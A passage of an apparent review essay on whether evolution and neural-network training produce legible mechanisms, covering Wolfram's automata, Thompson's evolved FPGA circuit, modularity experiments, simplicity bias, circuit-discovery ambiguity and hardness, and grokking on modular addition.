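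Houghton's independent experiments on the three-colour model show that the scoring method can greatly affect how far a search gets. He evolved 100 rules at a time for long lifetimes, in groups of four. Each generation, offspring of the best group replaced the worst group. When a group's score was the sum of its members' lifetimes, the best rule after 5,000 generations had a median lifetime of 48.5 steps. When the score was the lifetime of the group's best member, the median was 149 steps. The second method protects weaker rules that share a group with a strong one, which keeps the population varied. In a typical run, 97 of the 100 rules ended up with the same lifetime under the first method, compared with 29 under the second.

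Houghton was studying cooperation in evolution and didn't examine how the patterns work, so his results neither confirm nor contradict the claim about mechanoidal behaviour. But they do mean the number of mutations is a poor measure of how thorough a search has been.

### Measuring order with file compression

In 2024, Wolfram judged by eye whether his systems contained any mechanism. In his 2025 essay, he also runs each pattern through a standard lossless compression program and records the length of the result. Repetitive patterns produce shorter files than random-looking ones.

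The compressed size starts low because the all-white rule leaves almost nothing to record. It rises as the search moves through disorderly rules, peaks, and then falls. The average size over many runs rises and falls in the same way, even though the average error only goes down. For all the target rows tested except the very simple ones, the final sizes were far below those of random rules.

Part of this regularity could be trivial, since three solid blocks are easy to compress. But a pattern that widens steadily for 50 steps contains 1 + 3 + 5 + … + 101 = 2,601 cells, and the target specifies only the last 101, about 4% of the total. Most of the regularity must be in cells that the target doesn't specify.

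Compressed size is still a weak guide to legibility. Each of these patterns can be described exactly in little more than 128 bits by giving the 64-entry rule, the starting cell and the number of steps. The compressed file can be much longer, because a compression program relies on things like repeated strings and doesn't find this description. A pattern that compresses well may also be hard to explain, because a large, plain background can surround a small, complicated region that produces the result.

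*Towards a Theory of Bugs* (Wolfram, 2026) describes a three-colour automaton that turns a block of n cells into a block of 2n. The pattern looks complicated, and the time it takes to settle varies in a random-looking way. But its boundary either stays still or moves inwards, and the region inside follows rule 122, which can never die out. Wolfram argues from these facts that the pattern must always settle at the right size. We can therefore understand why the final result is right without being able to predict the details of how the pattern reaches it.

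Running a solution for longer than the search did is a better test than compressing it. Wolfram evolved patterns whose edges were supposed to advance by one cell every n steps. Many drifted from the correct rate when he ran them past step 50, especially for larger n. For rates above about 0.74 cells per step, the search tended to add a wide "hat" at the top of the pattern instead of producing a steadily sloping edge. Someone who inferred a steady edge from the good score would have been wrong about the mechanism.

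Success and compressibility aren't always correlated. In *Games between Programs*, Wolfram (2026) had small programs play repeated games against each other. Among all 19,683 cellular automata of one three-colour type, the highest scorers tended to behave simply. But he found no strong relation between score and compressed size among the 956 distinct three-state machines, which change internal state in response to an opponent's moves.

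### Compressing a network's weights

A 2026 working notebook on the Wolfram Cloud, *1011 / Sin / Sinc*, seems to find the opposite trend in neural networks, reporting that they "become less compressible throughout training". It covers small ReLU networks trained on a step function and two wave-like curves, along with a handwritten-digit task. At intervals during training, the code saves the weights, compresses them with gzip and records the compression ratio. The notebook has not been peer-reviewed, and some of its headings are still questions.

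This doesn't contradict the automaton result, because the 2025 essay compresses an automaton's behavior, whereas the notebook compresses the settings that produce a network's behavior. The closest equivalent to those settings in an automaton is the list of 64 rule entries. That list starts out entirely white and becomes less uniform as mutations accumulate, including mutations to entries that the pattern never uses. The list can therefore become harder to compress while the pattern becomes simpler.

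Gzip is also badly suited to weights. It searches for exact repeats, so it may treat two weights that differ only in the seventh decimal place as unrelated, although the difference has almost no effect on the network. Networks also commonly start with all their biases at exactly zero, which gzip compresses very well, so some of the change may come only from the biases moving away from zero.

Another question in the notebook is whether the rank of the weight matrices falls during training. A lower rank would mean that fewer independent patterns of weights account for the whole layer, and gzip could easily miss that kind of structure. Sakabe et al. (2026) studied networks with two-valued weights using a measure designed to detect more than simple statistical regularity, and it generally followed the training loss more closely than entropy did. This measure still describes the weights, not the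 steps of the computation.

### What changes in the 2024 claim

The 2025 results weaken the claim that selection typically produces tangled mechanisms. A blind search with no reward for simplicity can produce an orderly mechanism if the target is strict and the search reaches it. The results also suggest that lifetime is a poor test, since so many disorderly patterns satisfy it.

However, the 2024 rule arrays that learned a numerical function, rather than a lifetime, were tangled too. The difference may be how much a system can store. In the automata of Bocchese and colleagues, specifying a row of 101 four-colour cells takes 202 bits, but a four-colour rule holds only 128, so the rule has to exploit some regularity in the row. A rule array can store far more. This explanation fits the cases so far, but nobody has tested it by giving a rule array and an automaton the same strict target.

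Wolfram hasn't extended the revision to machine learning. His 2025 essay is about biology and mentions machine learning only as the success that encouraged him to try evolving automata again. In June 2026, he repeated that adaptive evolution tends to meet even simple, fixed objectives in a complicated way. A month later, he wrote that what machine learning constructs is overwhelmingly unlikely to be an "understandable mechanism". He supports this with Turing machines and cellular automata, not with new experiments on networks.

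His standard for a mechanism may be too demanding. In the games essay, he evolved a ten-state machine that eventually beats every two-state opponent. He says there is no obvious way to describe the mechanism of such evolved strategies, but he gives at least a partial mechanism for this one when he explains that it settles into different groups of states against different opponents. He also uses this to explain some of its losses to three-state opponents, for which it has no suitable group.

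An older paper on a related model, *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata* (1998), goes further. It analyses automata evolved to decide whether a row contains more black or white cells, and explains how they work through uniform or patterned regions and the boundaries between them, which move and interact like particles. The analysis also explains particular mistakes. One early rule gives the wrong answer for a row that is 58% black because it expands the white blocks, while a rule from four generations later gets the same row right.

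The same study describes a checkerboard region that had no benefit when it first appeared and became useful only later. This fits Wolfram's view that selection builds with whatever happens to be available, but the researchers could still explain what the checkerboard was for.

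## Electronic and logic circuits designed by evolution

An automaton's rule and starting row fully determine its behavior. A physical circuit's behavior depends partly on heat, timing and stray electrical effects that don't appear in its diagram, and selection can favor circuits that rely on these effects.

In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved a circuit directly on a reconfigurable chip, testing each candidate on the hardware instead of in simulation. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes what he believed was the first such experiment. The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), whose logic and wiring a computer can change by writing bits into its memory. Thompson used a corner of 10 by 10 cells. Each cell computes a simple logical function of signals from its four neighbours, and 1,800 bits determine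 the cells' functions and connections.

The circuit had to tell apart two tones, square waves of 1 kHz and 10 kHz, by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock or a few external timing parts, but Thompson allowed neither. Each cell passes on a signal in a few nanoseconds, while one period of the slower tone lasts a million nanoseconds.

Thompson started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. The score was essentially the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. In each generation the best string survived unchanged, and the other 49 came from recombining good strings and changing an average of 2.7 bits in each. An earlier scoring method had failed; it registered only whether the output was above or below the threshold for a logical 1. He concluded that the score has to reward very small improvements.

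After 220 generations, the best circuit did little more than copy its input to its output. By generation 1,100, the best circuit's output stayed at a nearly steady 5 volts for the slower tone. Later circuits lost this neat behaviour and produced waveforms that Thompson says would look absurd to a digital designer. The last unwanted spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100, and he stopped the run at generation 5,000, after two to three weeks.

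### What was inside the circuit

To find which cells the circuit needed, Thompson held the outputs of randomly chosen cells constant at 0 or 1 and kept each change that did not worsen performance. Only 32 cells were left unclamped. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he clamped them. One was essential even though no neighbour used the output of its logic function. Thompson suggested that such cells acted through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

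Later analysis showed that the circuit responds to the length of the high pulse in each input cycle, which is 500 microseconds at 1 kHz and 50 microseconds at 10 kHz. It does so even for a single pulse, which the search never tested, and settles on the right output within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse's end.

Puzzlingly, the circuit seems to do nothing during the pulse. Its logic diagram contains feedback loops, but a high input forces some gates to fixed values, which breaks most of the loops within about 20 nanoseconds. Measurements of power consumption and internal signals also showed no activity. When the pulse ends, one group of cells starts to oscillate in a way that depends on the pulse's length, and two other groups turn this difference into a steady output. The analysts could simulate this last stage and explain the unconnected cells, which lie on or beside the paths between the groups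 and fine-tune the signal delays.

The researchers could not find what stores the length of the pulse. They guessed that it was a stray capacitance that slowly charges or discharges, but the behaviour did not appear in simulation or in a copy made from separate chips.

So most of the mechanism can be described briefly, but the description is missing one physical component. The description still lets us predict that the circuit is very unlikely to fail suddenly after months of normal operation, because every high half-cycle resets it to the same logical state. A charging capacitor would be a very simple timer, but nobody could see it in the diagram, so the missing component isn't evidence of computational irreducibility.

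A mechanism like this depends on its surroundings. The circuit worked perfectly over the temperature range, about 10°C wide, that the chip was exposed to during evolution. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output for one of the tones became unsteady.

Thompson also loaded the final population onto a different region of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7%, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same type. He proposed evolving future circuits on about ten chips at different temperatures, which would select them under perturbation, as in Wolfram's robustness tests.

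### Radio chips with evolved shapes

Engineers now use automated search to design parts of commercial-style chips where the physics matters just as much. Karahan, Liu and colleagues (2024), a team led by Kaushik Sengupta at Princeton, describe one method in *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives and integrated circuits*. Inverse design starts with the desired behaviour and searches for a structure that produces it, in this case a metal shape that guides high-frequency signals. A neural network trained to predict how a shape will behave is much faster than a full electromagnetic simulation, so a computer can try many shapes and produce a design in minutes.

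The resulting shapes look random, and Sengupta has said that people can't really understand them. Engineers do know the equations that govern a metal shape and can simulate it accurately, but they lack an explanation of why this particular shape works that is shorter than the simulation. The neural network doesn't provide one either, because its predictions are faster than the simulation's but just as hard to interpret.

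### Goals that share a subproblem

Thompson explains that engineers keep circuits manageable by dividing them into parts, limiting how the parts interact, and repeating this at higher levels. Nothing in his experiment rewarded such a division, and he wasn't surprised that the evolved circuit lacked one. If selection produced modules (parts with many internal connections and few external ones), a person could study each one separately.

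Kashtan and Alon (2005), in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, found that a changing target can have this effect. They evolved circuits made of Nand gates, which output false only when both inputs are true. With one fixed goal, the circuits came out non-modular. They then switched every 20 generations between two goals with four inputs:

goal 1 = (x Xor y) And (z Xor w)

goal 2 = (x Xor y) Or (z Xor w)

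Both goals require the same two XOR operations and differ only in how they combine the results. When the goal alternated between the two, the circuits evolved separate modules for the shared operations and adapted quickly after each switch.

The two goals require different outputs when exactly one of the Xors is true, which happens for 8 of the 16 possible inputs. A circuit that is perfect for one goal therefore gets only half the outputs right when the goal switches. Switching favors circuits with a separate part for each Xor, because they can recover by changing only the part that combines the two, while a tangled circuit may need changes throughout.

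Evolution toward a fixed goal can produce non-modular circuits even when the goal itself can be divided into parts. *Facilitated Variation*, a paper from 2008, describes this outcome for a goal made of two Xors and an Or.

Alternating the target doesn't always increase modularity, though. In the gene-network model of *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015), modularity did not increase for any combination of parameters, even when only half of the target changed.

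### A cost on connections

A fixed target can also lead to modules if connections are penalized. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) evolved small neural networks with eight inputs, treated as the pixels of a retina. Certain patterns on the left four pixels count as an object, and so do certain patterns on the right four. The network had to report whether both sides contained an object, and its score was the percentage of the 256 possible images it classified correctly.

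They compared selection for accuracy alone with selection for accuracy and low connection cost, defined as the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. To make accuracy more important, they considered the cost only 25% of the time. They ran each version 50 times, evolving 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations each time.

They measured modularity with a standard score called Q, which is the share of connections that fall inside modules minus the share expected if the connections were random. An algorithm looks for the division into modules that gives the highest Q. In a network with two equal modules, about half of random connections would fall inside a module. If 90% do, Q is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

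| Median result or share of runs | Accuracy alone | Accuracy and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Modularity (Q) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Neurons that exactly answer the left and right subproblems | 0% | 39% |
| Generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

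The fourth row is the best evidence of a readable mechanism. In those networks, one neuron indicates whether there is an object on the left, another does the same for the right, and later neurons combine the two. A person can state what each intermediate value means and check it against every image. The other 61% had no such pair of neurons, so the cost makes readable steps more likely but doesn't guarantee them.

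Clune and colleagues also searched for accurate networks at every combination of connection cost and modularity. They found perfect networks throughout, including many that were non-modular and had high connection costs. Selection for accuracy alone therefore does not favor modules, just as selection for lifetime did not favor the simple solution in Wolfram's rule arrays. However, the accurate networks with the lowest connection costs were modular, and a small added pressure to reduce that cost was enough to make modular networks evolve. The networks also became more accurate, perhaps because they had fewer connections to get right. This is a counterexample to the idea that we must give up performance to get understandable systems, although only for a very small task.

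The result held when the cost was the number of connections instead of their length, and when the inputs were in random positions. It did not appear when mutations were simply ten times as likely to remove a connection as to add one. *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* reports that, in a different model, modular goals lead to modular structure if mutations multiply the connection strengths by random numbers, but not if they add random numbers. Multiplying a strength close to zero leaves it close to zero, so weak connections tend to stay weak.

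Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, found that a connection cost also leads networks to evolve a hierarchy of modules. These networks performed better and adapted faster. Without the cost, networks did not become hierarchical even on hierarchical tasks.

A high Q doesn't prove that modules have separate functions, however. When Clune and colleagues used a task that needs information from all eight pixels at once, the connection cost still raised modularity, though to a lower level than on the divisible task. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) notes that modularity in graph theory differs in important ways from what engineers mean by a modular system.

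### Do ordinary networks become modular?

Training by gradient descent usually has a fixed target and no penalty for connections, so these experiments suggest that it would produce few modules. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) tested this on image classifiers in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*. They divided each network's neurons into 12 clusters and, for each cluster, calculated the share of its neurons' total connection strength that led outside it. The sum of these shares is the n-cut, and a lower value means the clusters are better separated. Their untrained networks, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, had n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4, so about 86% of a typical cluster's connection strength led outside it.

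Training usually lowered the n-cut, but a few large weights can do that without any meaningful arrangement. Filan and colleagues therefore compared each trained network with 50 copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. Networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, tended to be more clustered than their copies. Weight decay lowered the n-cut before the researchers removed the weakest connections, but made these networks less clustered relative to their shuffled copies. Six large networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, were each more clustered than at least 99 of 100 shuffled copies.

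These differences are consistent but not large. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier account of the work, describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Of ten networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, only one was more clustered than all its shuffled copies, and five were less clustered than all of theirs.

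Filan and colleagues also tried a task that divides as neatly as the retina problem. Each image contained two unrelated handwritten digits side by side, and the answer was the last digit of their sum. Networks trained on this task were more clustered relative to their shuffled copies than networks that saw two examples of the same digit, but their n-cuts were no lower. As with the fixed logical goals, a divisible task was not enough to produce a clearly divided network.

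In a small test on shrunken images of digits, adding a penalty for poor clustering to the loss produced more clustered networks with little drop in accuracy. The penalty resembles Clune's connection cost, but it targets clustering directly.

Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, found mixed evidence on whether each cluster of neurons has a distinct function. Removing a cluster typically reduced accuracy more than removing a random group of the same size from the same layer, and it was easier to find inputs that activated a whole cluster at once. But the clusters didn't seem to specialise in particular kinds of image, so a cluster can matter to a network even if nobody can yet say what it does.

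## Small networks trained on true-or-false functions

Clune and colleagues produced modular networks by penalising connections. Ordinary training usually has no such penalty, but it may favour simple functions anyway. Far more settings of a network's weights produce simple functions than complicated ones, so even picking weights at random would tend to produce a simple function. Theorists call this tendency *simplicity bias*, and it is the main theoretical reason to expect that we can understand what training produces.

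Boolean functions are convenient for studying this bias because they are easy to write down in full. Seven inputs have 2^7 = 128 possible combinations, so a function is a list of 128 zeros and ones. There are 2^128 such lists, or about 3.4 × 10^38.

### Why random weights favour simple functions

We can see the effect in a single neuron with two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1. The neuron outputs 1 if ux + vy + c is positive and 0 otherwise. Of the 16 possible functions of two such inputs, two are constant, meaning they give the same output for every input. If all 16 were equally likely, we would get a constant function 12.5% of the time. If we instead draw u, v and c uniformly at random between −1 and 1, we get one with probability 13/24, or about 54%, because many different weights produce the same constant function. When c is positive, for example, the output is always 1 unless u, v or their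 sum is negative enough to outweigh c.

A single neuron can't compute some functions, such as XOR. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) used a network with two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons each, which can compute almost all of the 2^128 functions of seven inputs. Before training it, they drew its weights at random, up to ten billion times, and counted how often each function came up.

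In ten billion draws, some functions came up again and again, and all the frequent ones had short descriptions. If all functions were equally likely, the same one would almost certainly never have come up twice. The frequencies closely followed a formula that gives the r-th most common function a probability of about 1/(89r), so the most common function comes up about once in 89 draws and the thousandth about once in 89,000. If the formula holds for all 2^128 functions, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but nobody can check this directly because nearly all the functions are too rare to appear. Drawing the weights from a different distribution made little difference.

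Valle Pérez and colleagues relate a function's probability to its complexity with this bound:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K̃(f) + b)

Here P(f) is the probability that random weights produce the function f, and K̃(f) is an estimate of the function's Kolmogorov complexity in bits. The constants a and b depend on the design of the network but not on f. The constant a determines how fast the limit on P(f) falls as complexity rises, and b raises or lowers it for every function. If a is 1, each extra bit halves the limit, so 100 extra bits lower it by a factor of about 10^30.

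The bound comes from algorithmic information theory. If we choose the bits of a program by flipping coins, any particular program of L bits comes up with probability 2^−L, so outputs that a short program can produce come up often. Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Binarized neural networks converge toward algorithmic simplicity*, use this relationship in reverse to estimate the complexity of a small block of weights from how often very simple model computers print it. But weights with no pattern can still compute a simple function.

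The bound implies that if some functions are much more likely than others, the likely ones must be simple. Because it is only an upper limit, it doesn't prove that a network has a bias. The evidence that neural networks are strongly biased comes from the sampling experiment.

The result also depends on how simplicity is measured. Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function's 128 outputs in a fixed order and estimated its complexity with a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which gzip also uses. They found similar patterns with other measures, including the size of the smallest logical formula for the function and how often changing one input changes the output. These measures don't always agree. A function that reports whether an odd number of inputs are on can be described in one sentence, but changing any single input flips its output, so it is as complex as possible by the last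 measure.

### Making the bias weaker

Valle Pérez and colleagues also trained their network, and found that it generalised better when the target was simple. This fits the theory, but it doesn't show that simplicity bias was the cause, because they had no similar network without the bias to compare it with. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, adjusted the bias and measured how generalisation changed.

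The networks had seven inputs and ten layers of 40 neurons. Their activation function was tanh, an S-shaped curve that squeezes each neuron's total input into the range from −1 to 1. The experiments compared two values of σw, which sets the spread of the random starting weights. When σw is large, tanh networks become chaotic, meaning that small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and the bias towards simple functions weakens. The two values were σw = 1, where the bias is about as strong as in a ReLU network, and σw = 8.

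For each target function, the researchers trained a small network on 64 of the 128 inputs until it got every answer right, then tested it on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starting points. About 1.8 × 10^19 functions match any given set of 64 training answers, and a learner that chose among them at random would get half the test answers wrong on average.

On simple targets, the networks with σw = 1 made far fewer errors than those with σw = 8. The function the σw = 1 networks learned most often was typically simpler than the target, while the σw = 8 networks typically learned functions more complex than it. Both did badly on very complex targets, where a preference for simplicity doesn't help.

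The networks with σw = 8 were still heavily biased toward simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were about 10^25 times more likely than the average function. But this bias was too weak to offset the much larger number of complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability of about 2^−K, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely overall. If the probability falls only as 2^(−0.8K), the total for each level grows as 2^(0.2K). Functions of 120 bits would then be about a million times more likely, taken together, than functions of 20 bits.

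Wolfram's rule arrays lost the straight-line solution for the same reason: wandering lines vastly outnumbered it. A neural network with a strong enough bias toward simple functions avoids this problem because many more weight settings produce each simple function than each complex one. Wolfram's argument doesn't account for this difference.

Mingard and colleagues found similar effects in larger tanh networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs. Increasing σw or adding layers made these networks generalise worse. They couldn't calculate the probabilities of individual functions for images, so this evidence depends on the larger networks' resemblance to the smaller system. In ReLU networks, changing σw barely affected the bias towards simplicity. The researchers also couldn't make the bias much stronger than usual, so these experiments don't show whether a stronger one would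 help or hurt.

### Does the architecture or gradient descent do the work?

If we repeatedly drew random weights and kept only the draws that got every training example right, we would mostly keep functions that many different weight settings produce. If gradient descent finds functions at about the same rates, it contributes little beyond speed, and the simplicity of the learned functions comes from the architecture and the starting weights.

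Valle Pérez and colleagues tested this for one target function. They compared how often two variants of gradient descent found each function with an estimate of how often random draws would find it. The rates agreed closely, with some scatter. They called this promising but said that the question needed much further work. (Plain stochastic gradient descent, the version that uses a few examples at a time, didn't fit all the training examples in their task.)

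Mingard and colleagues made a similar comparison using the complexity of the learned functions. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs has a probability of about (1 − ε)^m of matching m training examples by luck. If it is wrong on a tenth of inputs, it has about a 12% chance of matching 20 examples. The researchers combined this probability with how often random networks produce functions of each complexity level. This let them predict the main features of what gradient descent learned, for both σw = 1 and σw = 8, without simulating any training.

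This is good evidence about small networks and true-or-false functions. But changing σw also changes where gradient descent starts and how it moves, so the experiment doesn't completely separate the effects of the architecture from those of training. Mingard and colleagues accept that gradient descent can add useful biases. They say it probably makes feature learning possible, where a network develops an internal representation of the properties that matter. They also think that much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4 likely comes from biases added by the optimiser.

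The journal's referees disagreed about how much the work explains, according to the published *Peer Review File*. One objected that nobody uses a ten-layer network on seven true-or-false inputs, and wanted the title to name that narrow setting. Mingard and colleagues replied that they get very similar results from the theory of infinitely wide networks. Another referee thought this theory had already largely explained why wide networks generalise, but recommended publication after the team clarified what was new: the existing theory describes how a network's bias must match its task, but not why the two so often match.

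The comparison with random weights predicts which function a network will learn, but it doesn't account for feature learning. This is its most important gap for our question, because features are part of how the network computes that function.

### Two mechanisms for XOR

A network can compute a simple function through a complicated mechanism. The network of Valle Pérez and colleagues has about 2,000 weights and biases. When random values for these produce a function that always outputs 1, one short sentence predicts the network's behaviour perfectly. But its 80 neurons are still computing sums with random weights, and the final total never falls below zero. Simplicity bias makes it likely that a short description of the outputs exists, which is behavioural faithfulness in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, but the steps that produce those outputs may have no short description.

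Even a small, tidy network can compute the same function in different ways. Here are two for XOR:

difference network = ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x)

counting network = ReLU(x + y) − 2·ReLU(x + y − 1)

| x, y | Neurons in the difference network | Total | Neurons in the counting network | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
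| 1, 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 2 and 1 | 0 |

In the difference network, one neuron detects "x but not y" and the other detects "y but not x". In the counting network, one neuron counts how many inputs are on, and the other detects when both are on, in which case the network subtracts 2. Both networks give the same output for all four input combinations, so a loss that uses only those combinations is the same for both.

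We can tell the two networks apart by changing a neuron's value or by trying other inputs. If we record the second neuron's value for the input (1, 1) and substitute it while the network processes (1, 0), the difference network still outputs 1, but the counting network outputs −1. The networks also generalise differently. They agree on the training examples, but for the input (0.5, 0.5), the difference network outputs 0 and the counting network outputs 1.

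Weight decay would favour the difference network, although the counting network is just as easy to understand. If we leave out the bias, the squared weights add up to 6 in the difference network and 9 in the counting network. Rescaling the neurons lowers both sums but doesn't change their order.

Training could also produce a mixture. If we put the two networks side by side and average their outputs, we get a network of four neurons that also computes XOR. Each mechanism supplies half of the answer, so it would make no sense to ask which one this network uses.

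### How many explanations fit one network

Méloux and colleagues measured this ambiguity in their XOR network. In one approach, they removed different combinations of neurons and connections and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret every neuron in each circuit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", that fitted its activations. The circuits had an average of about 536 valid interpretations each, more than 45,000 in total.

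In the other approach, they started with an algorithm and looked for neurons that could be carrying it out. They tried two algorithms. One was "x but not y, or y but not x", which resembles the difference network, and the other was "at least one, but not both", which is closer to the counting network. They found 159 matches between these algorithms and the neurons with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

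These totals make the disagreement look larger than it is. Méloux and colleagues list the results for another XOR network, where 4 of 56 possible logical formulas passed the test. Two of the four were "at least one, and not both" and "not (both or neither)", which mean the same thing and match the same neurons. The other two only added a redundant step, so all four express the same idea. Much of the remaining choice was about which of two interchangeable neurons to label "at least one".

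The thousands of interpretations have a similar cause. One neuron in the published list has its highest value when neither input is on, a lower value when exactly one is on, and its lowest value when both are on. Méloux and colleagues allow only true-or-false labels, so they must divide these three values into two groups. Grouping the lower two values together makes the neuron mean "neither", while grouping the higher two makes it mean "not both". If the labels could describe the neuron as counting inputs, one description would cover both cases.

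Neurons in the next layer are ambiguous in another way. If a neuron receives "not both" and "neither", the first is never false while the second is true, because that would require the two original inputs to be both on and both off. Any two gates that differ only in that impossible case fit the neuron's behavior equally well. This ambiguity comes from a gap in the evidence and doesn't show that the network is tangled.

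The problem gets worse when networks have spare capacity. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. The number of explanations fell as the same network had to compute more logic gates at once, up to about four gates. This resembles Bocchese and colleagues' result for automata, where a small system had little room for anything except the regularity in its task.

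They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't search all of it, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Méloux and colleagues conclude that the standard tests can't guarantee a single explanation. In their experiments, choosing the circuit with the fewest parts didn't narrow the candidates to one, and they doubt that we should reject a completely different explanation just because it needs one extra neuron. They suggest combining several kinds of evidence and using stricter tests that require an explanation to account for every part of the network it leaves out.

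They also take seriously the objection that uniqueness may not matter. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. A similar argument came up in a dispute over interventions on language models. Makelov and colleagues warned that an intervention can activate normally dormant pathways, which would give a false picture of the network's mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied that the explanations were still useful for predicting and controlling the model.

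A network is still legible, in the sense used here, if several short descriptions all predict what it does. The ambiguity becomes serious when the descriptions make different predictions about new inputs or interventions, as they do for the difference and counting networks. Researchers can then test the new case and reject at least one description. Researchers have also disagreed about which algorithm describes networks trained on modular addition.

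### The cost of finding a circuit

Méloux and colleagues could list every circuit because their network had only 18 connections, which can be kept or removed in 2^18 = 262,144 combinations. The 2018 network of Valle Pérez and colleagues had 80 hidden neurons. Even if we ignore the individual connections and only keep or remove whole neurons, there are 2^80 combinations, more than 10^24, so a practical method has to avoid checking them all.

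Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied whether any method can reliably find circuits. One of their problems is to find a circuit of at most a given number of neurons that matches the whole network's output on one particular input. They proved that this problem is NP-complete. We can check a proposed answer to such a problem quickly, but no known method always finds one quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

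Finding the smallest circuit is even harder if it has to match the network on every possible input, because just checking a proposed circuit may require searching a huge number of inputs. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits that look accurate on test data sometimes fail elsewhere. They also showed that the difficulty remains in shallow networks, and they ruled out several kinds of fast method for finding a circuit close to the smallest. So even if we agreed to prefer the smallest explanation, we might not be able to find it.

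Some less ambitious searches are easy, such as finding a circuit that works on a given input and contains at least one neuron it can't do without. We can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. The resulting circuit may contain many unnecessary neurons, and removing neurons in a different order may give a different circuit. Adolfi and colleagues say that a popular automated method, which removes parts of a network if doing so has little effect, is well suited to this easier problem. This would help explain why its results can be useful even though they vary and include unnecessary parts.

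These worst-case results rule out a fast method that works for every network, assuming the usual beliefs about NP-complete problems, but they don't show that any particular trained network is hard to explain. The proofs translate known hard problems into questions about networks, and the resulting networks need not resemble trained ones. Adolfi and colleagues allow that training might produce some regularity that makes the search easier, though they think the evidence so far is against it. They also point out that programs for solving logic puzzles often work well on NP-complete problems in practice, and that researchers could try them on some circuit searches.

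Adolfi and colleagues' results are about how much computation it takes to find a small circuit, which may be easy to follow once someone has found it. Computational irreducibility is instead about how much computation it takes to predict a system whose rules we already know. If researchers can guess a likely algorithm from the mathematics of the task, they may be able to test that guess without searching through every possible circuit.

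## Networks trained on modular addition

The best-known understandable algorithm learned by a network comes from modular addition, a task whose mathematics helped researchers interpret the weights. Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because we subtract 12 when the total passes 12. In general, (a + b) mod p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p.

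In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained small transformers on modular addition with p = 113. They trained the main network on a random 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible input pairs, about 3,800 pairs, and tested it on the rest.

The network first replaces each input number, a and b, with a list of 128 values called an embedding. An attention step mixes the two embeddings in proportions that depend on a and b. The result passes through 512 ReLU neurons, and a final set of weights turns their outputs into 113 scores called logits, one for each possible answer. The network's answer is the one with the highest logit. The embeddings start out random and change during training like the other weights, so at first nothing in the network encodes that 6 comes after 5.

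After about 1,400 passes through the training data, the network had memorised every training pair but did badly on the others. Test accuracy stayed low for thousands more passes, then rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000. Power and colleagues first reported this delayed jump, known as *grokking*, in 2022.

### Addition as rotation

Suppose we space the numbers from 0 to p − 1 evenly around a circle. Adding a number then means turning through an angle, and sums with the same remainder after division by p land on the same point. We can also place consecutive numbers k steps apart, where k is a whole number called the frequency. The number a then sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p, and its embedding contains the cosine and sine of that angle.

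To add two angles, the network multiplies these values:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

It then compares the result with the angle of every possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

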